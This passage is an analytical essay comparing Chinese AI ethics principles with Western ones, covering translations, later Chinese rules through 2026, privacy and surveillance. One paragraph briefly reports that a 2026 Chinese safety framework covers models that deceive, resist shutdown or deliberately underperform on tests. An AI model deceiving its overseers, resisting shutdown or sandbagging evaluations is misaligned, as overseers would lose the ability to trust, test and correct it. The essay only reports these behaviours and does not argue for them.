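The Chinese text of the Initiative seems to draw directly on the Governance Principles. The four adjectives in the first row appear in the same order in both documents, whereas the Ethical Norms add "verifiable" and "predictable". The phrase in the last row does not appear in the Ethical Norms. The Initiative's call for human control, however, has the same wording as the Ethical Norms. Sheehan regards its inclusion as an endorsement by the top leadership.

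The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) also changed the meaning of what it borrowed from the 2019 Governance Principles. In the Principles, the words about benefiting humanity completed a sentence on more advanced AI. In the Initiative, they belong to a general statement about "people-centered" development, and the text includes no request for research on future systems. The Initiative makes agile governance more concrete by tying it to testing AI according to level of risk.

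In 2019 Zeng told Liu that many companies were developing human-centric AI, but that China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology. The Ethical Norms combined both ideas, but the Initiative kept only the human-centred one and dropped harmony between humans and machines.

### Where the rules stand in 2025 and 2026

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Cites the Governance Principles? |
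|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics review measures | Draft August 2025, trial version April 2026 | Binding | Not in the draft's list of legal bases |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | Statute, but no new duties for developers | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | None | The release notice cites the 2023 Initiative instead |

The review measures do the most to turn the 2019 ideas into obligations. The industry ministry and ten other bodies issued the draft, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates. The laboratory in the earlier example would have to submit its plan to an ethics committee if its project posed ethical risks covered by the draft, along with an assessment of how people might use, misuse or abuse the system. The committee would check, among other things, that users could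 intervene in the system's basic operations and that logs made its workings traceable. It would have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for revisions, and could later suspend or terminate the project.

This is a real barrier that neither set of 2019 principles created, but the committee could be the laboratory's own. For activities on a special list, the authorities would also organise a second review by experts. The draft makes an exception where existing registration or approval procedures, such as those for generative AI, already require compliance with ethics rules. Some of the most widely used systems could therefore avoid the second review.

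Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of the three but requires the least of companies. In it, the state promises to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it mainly as a policy signal, and as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

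Framework 3.0 comes from TC260, a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 has issued a new version every year since 2024, so the series is an example of agile governance, a term used in its principles. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as a way of implementing the 2023 Initiative. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told 华侨网 that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it to assess companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise wrote that the previous version was not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

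The 2019 clause asked for research on the risks of more advanced AI. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards body TC260, is far more specific about those risks. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that its speed and direction may exceed human foresight and control. One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control. According to MIRI, the framework also covers deception by models and reports of systems that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly on tests.

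The change of institutions may explain why the newer documents do not cite the Governance Principles. Experts attached to the science ministry wrote the 2019 text, while the internet regulator and the industry ministry led the later work. Newer documents still use some of its vocabulary. In May 2026 TC260 also published ethics guidelines for AI applications, which Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft. According to World Internet Conference (2026), the guidelines are a reference document that lists "agile co-governance" among its principles and calls for humans to hold "leadership over AI applications".

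In his July 2026 speech, Xi also called for keeping AI "always under human control" and for measures against loss of control. Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, considers this Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but doubts that it shows a concern with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Xi also called for new laws and regulations. The State Council had planned an initial system of AI laws by 2025, and in October 2026 Concordia AI was still reporting on experts' drafts of a general AI law.

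## How the Chinese sets compare with Western ones

Most of what BAAI and the expert committee asked for in 2019 also appears in Western AI principles of the time. Fjeld and colleagues, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, measured this kind of overlap in 2020 by coding 36 prominent documents, including the Beijing AI Principles, and sorting their contents into eight themes: fairness, privacy, transparency (including whether people can explain a system's decisions), accountability, safety together with security, the promotion of human values, the professional duties of those who build AI, and human control. They thought these themes might be the "normative core" of AI ethics. Fung and Etienne (2021), who compared the Governance Principles with the European Union's guidelines in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, doubt that the agreement is very deep.

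Both Chinese texts fit seven of the eight themes easily, but they fit the eighth, human control, less well. Although BAAI and the committee want AI to be controllable, neither asks that people be able to appeal a machine's decision to a human. The EU's experts made "human agency and oversight" one of their seven requirements, while the Chinese committee took up the subject only in 2021.

A larger review by researchers at ETH Zurich covered 84 documents and found that writers around the world were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The researchers stopped collecting on 23 April 2019, a month before BAAI published, and accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Neither Chinese text is among the 84, nor is any other document from a Chinese issuer, so the review cannot show whether China was part of the convergence. The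 researchers also found that writers who used the same word often disagreed about what it meant and whom it applied to.

A shared keyword shows that two groups of drafters think a topic belongs on the list, and often that one group has read the other's work. MERICS notes that parts of the Governance Principles closely resemble the EU's guidelines, and takes this as a sign that Chinese researchers were studying European work. But drafters can borrow a heading without adopting the commitments that came with it.

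In June 2019 China endorsed the G20 AI principles along with the other members. The G20 took the core of its text from the OECD, including the principle that those who build and run AI should respect human rights and democratic values. China is a one-party state, and its government plainly did not mean the same thing by "democratic values" as most OECD members do.

### Wording on advanced AI

Western writers addressed AGI and superintelligence before BAAI did. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, drew up 23 principles at a conference in Asilomar, California. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter on its approach to building AGI. A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's guidelines.

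| Set | Terms for advanced AI | What the drafters ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, existential risk | Strict control of self-improving systems, and superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity |
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | AGI | Safety research, and help for a rival that is close to AGI and takes safety seriously |
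| EU expert group, April 2019 | "Longer-term concerns", with AGI and superintelligence in a footnote | Regular assessment of such concerns |
| OECD principles, May 2019 | None | Nothing specific to advanced AI |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Augmented intelligence, AGI, superintelligence | Research on risks, and "strategic designs" |
| Governance Principles, June 2019 | More advanced future AI | Research on risks, and anticipation of them |

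The EU's experts gave AI's long-term dangers one short passage. They argued that remote dangers deserve regular attention if their impact could be very high, but added in a footnote that many people consider AGI and superintelligence unrealistic.

The Asilomar principles, which are more than two years older than the Beijing AI Principles, have a whole part on longer-term issues, and OpenAI's entire charter is about AGI. Both texts count against Danit Gal's claim, in the essay for Nesta, that the long-term outlook of the Beijing AI Principles is unique. But Gal was mainly discussing documents with government backing, and the claim is much closer to the truth for those. Of the state-supported bodies in the table, only BAAI named AGI and superintelligence in the main text of its principles.

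BAAI asked for much less than the two American groups did. If the new model in the earlier example was designed to improve itself, the Asilomar principles would require the laboratory to have strict safety and control measures, not just a study of the risks, although nobody specified what counts as strict.

OpenAI goes further still by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Beijing AI Principles seek to avoid a "malicious AI race" but do not suggest that any competitor should give way. However, OpenAI's promise is easy to escape, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough.

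Gal also described the link to Chinese philosophy as unique, and this part of the claim is stronger. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, reports that Zeng proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value while serving on the expert group drafting UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved. Others could not accept the word "harmony" or the slogan about a community with a shared future, and the drafters settled on "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". All 193 member states adopted the result. The negotiators kept a related idea, that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

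### Collective goods and individual protection

Fung and Etienne argue that Chinese and European drafters used similar headings for different purposes. In their account, the EU's experts, shaped by the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarianism, set out to protect individuals from known harms, including harms by the state. The Chinese committee told developers which collective goods to pursue because it wrote in a Confucian tradition, in which a virtuous and competent government leads people towards a harmonious society.

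The difference would affect how strictly a rule binds. On this view, a system either meets a European requirement or fails it, while a Chinese principle is more often an ideal that a developer can approach by degrees.

Some of the wording supports them. Forms of "promote" appear thirteen times in the eight principles in the official English version. The emphasis is also in the Chinese original, which uses two verbs of this kind, *cujin* and *tuidong*, twelve times. When writing about discrimination, the EU's experts specified gender, ethnicity and disability, while the Chinese committee mentioned regions, industries and "disadvantaged groups" without saying which groups.

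Fung and Etienne's main example, on bias, does not hold for the Chinese original. They contrast the European demand that AI "must be fair" with a Chinese aim to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". That phrase appears in the official English version, which they cite, but not in the Chinese, where the committee calls for eliminating bias and discrimination by steadily improving technology and management. New America published a translation without the phrase on the same day.

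The EU's experts wanted developers to remove identifiable discriminatory bias "where possible" when collecting data. On this point the Chinese committee was, if anything, stricter, though its reference to steady improvement suggests it did not expect quick results. Fung and Etienne's other example is better supported, since the committee asked developers to "continuously improve" transparency, whereas the Europeans required it.

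Fung and Etienne also leave out the Beijing AI Principles, which fit their argument less well. *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* calls for respect for human dignity, freedom and autonomy. These are all individual values, and the national Governance Principles, which the expert committee issued a month later, use none of the three words. The Western texts aren't purely individualist either. The OECD's first principle concerns inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and one of the EU's seven requirements is societal and environmental well-being. The Chinese and Western texts therefore differ in how much weight they give to individual and collective values, and the difference is greater for the national Chinese text than for BAAI's.

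They also claim that Chinese governance starts from what AI is doing, not from "what AI might become". The clause on higher-level AI directly contradicts this, because the committee calls there for research on the risks of systems that did not yet exist. Chinese scholars also discussed future AI. Zhu read 262 Chinese journal articles on AI ethics, nearly all from 2019 and 2020, and found that 88 raised threats to human agency. This category included whether AGI could be a moral agent and what would happen after a "singularity", the point at which AI advances beyond human understanding or control.

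The national Governance Principles and the EU's guidelines show about the same official interest in future AI. Fung and Etienne could reply that one sentence at the end of a document does not define an approach, and seven of the eight Governance Principles do concern present systems. But the EU's guidelines also mostly concern present systems, with only a short passage on future AI and a sceptical footnote.

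The Confucian explanation is harder to test. Zhu's articles give it some support, because the scholars rarely analysed sexism or racism in AI at any length and wrote more about the digital divide and monopolies. But they also worried about online shops charging customers different prices for the same product, which harms individuals.

Fung and Etienne themselves point out that people in Japan, which has a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, have rather low trust in their government. A simpler explanation for the frequent use of "promote" is that the committee answered to the office in charge of the State Council's AI development plan. Experts whose sponsor wants to build an industry are likely to use the word often, whatever their philosophy.

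### Rights, interests and privacy

Both English versions of the Governance Principles include respect for "human rights" as a premise of AI development, but the Chinese original has *renlei quanyi*, "the rights and interests of humanity". The usual Chinese word for human rights, *renquan*, has been in China's constitution since 2004, so the committee could have used it without controversy.

The translators knew the difference, because both English versions use "rights and interests" when *quanyi* appears again in the next principle, on fairness, where it refers to stakeholders. Four years later, the Global AI Governance Initiative used the phrase *renlei quanyi* again, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translated it as "the rights and interests of humanity".

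A human right belongs to each person and limits what a government may do to that person, even for the benefit of others. Interests can be weighed against each other, and the interests of humanity are collective. The Chinese wording is therefore better evidence for Fung and Etienne's thesis than the phrase on bias, but they worked from the English and missed it. Still, one shouldn't read too much into the wording, since *quanyi* does include rights and is an ordinary legal term, used in China's consumer protection law. MERICS rightly warned that the reference to "human rights" in the English version of the Governance Principles did not imply support for liberal democratic values, but the Chinese text contains no such reference.

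Fung and Etienne write that European privacy rules protect personal data from both companies and the state, while the Chinese guidelines are aimed only at private companies and malicious actors. But the Chinese privacy principle contains no such limit. In it, the committee calls for boundaries at every stage of handling personal information and opposes "any" theft or illegal collection, without mentioning companies or the state, so a reader could take it to cover the police.

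The exception comes from the laws surrounding the principle. If a statute lets the police collect facial data at a railway station, the collection is not illegal, and the committee's objection does not apply. MERICS describes China's data protection rules as strict on companies but says they leave the government "nearly unrestrained power" to gather data for public security. Fung and Etienne are right about Chinese practice but wrong about the text. They also slightly oversimplify the European side, because the EU's general data protection law does not cover national security, and police work falls under a separate directive.

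They attribute the Chinese arrangement to public trust, comparing the state to a parent who looks after a child's personal information. MERICS has evidence against this. In a 2019 survey, more than 70 percent of respondents were concerned about privacy violations from facial recognition. When Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2018 that Chinese people were more willing to trade privacy for convenience, social media users reacted furiously. A visitor to a wildlife park in Hangzhou sued it over facial recognition at the entrance and won. Privacy was also the most common topic in Zhu's sample, appearing in 99 of the 262 articles. However, people can trust their government in general and still dislike being watched, and the lawsuit was against a park rather than the police.

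### Surveillance and the replies to it

The most serious criticism of the Chinese principles is that the state that sponsored them was using AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. MERICS wrote in 2021 that the authorities were holding at least one million Muslims in detention camps in Xinjiang, and that AI played a large part in monitoring Uighurs and other minorities there. Several video surveillance projects elsewhere in China required software that could detect Uighurs. Most AI principles address accidental bias, but these systems could be discriminatory even when they worked exactly as their buyers intended.

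MERICS lists Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking minorities, yet a Megvii executive sat on the seven-member committee whose principles called for an end to discrimination in AI. Megvii also had its own ethics committee, supposedly with a whistleblowing procedure, but one of the foreign experts it listed as a member said he had never joined. The government is often a major customer of such firms, so they have little reason to object to what it buys.

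MERICS argues that Party leaders see no contradiction here because they treat security and stability as the highest collective goods and claim to be the only legitimate judges of what the collective needs. Like Fung and Etienne, MERICS sees a collective emphasis, but it interprets that emphasis much more darkly. If the state alone defines the common good, it can present the surveillance of a minority as a service to the majority. MERICS also speculates that "human-machine harmony" might be meant to prepare people for more monitoring, though Zeng's own account suggests instead that harmony is about living alongside future AI.

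MERICS itself offers one of several replies to the charge of hypocrisy. It warns against treating all Chinese research on AI ethics as a tool of the state, and credits many scholars with a genuine wish to make AI beneficial. Zhu's evidence is more mixed. Fewer than half of the 262 articles mentioned a real AI scandal, and the companies they mentioned most were Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The scholars may have been sincere and found foreign cases safer to discuss, but this focus also means that few of them tested Chinese practice against Chinese principles.

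Fung and Etienne also reply that democracies use these tools too. They cite a Carnegie Endowment study which found that 51 percent of advanced democracies deployed AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. The figures count countries rather than cameras or detainees, so a democracy with one smart traffic system counts the same as China, and the comparison is very weak evidence about repression.

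The better reply is that nobody could penalise a company for ignoring the Asilomar principles, the EU's guidelines were voluntary, and the OECD's principles are only a recommendation. Zhu notes that critics suspect companies and governments generally of "ethics washing", or publishing guidelines to avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, used that phrase about the European guidelines in 2019. He complained that industry had dominated the group and that its red lines had disappeared.

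MERICS accepts that the gap between principle and practice is "not unique to China", but considers it particularly wide there. This seems right. A European who objected to police cameras could go to an independent court or vote for a party that opposed them, however weak the guidelines were. MERICS found that public anger in China sometimes changed how companies and regulators behaved, but did not limit the state's own surveillance. The 2023 Initiative went further than the Governance Principles by opposing bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, but it is no more enforceable.

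The EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. The Act refers to the 2019 guidelines by the EU's experts, and its duties take effect in stages. The OECD revised its principles the same year, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Asilomar principles never became binding, but the institute behind them later organised the 2023 pause letter that Zeng signed.
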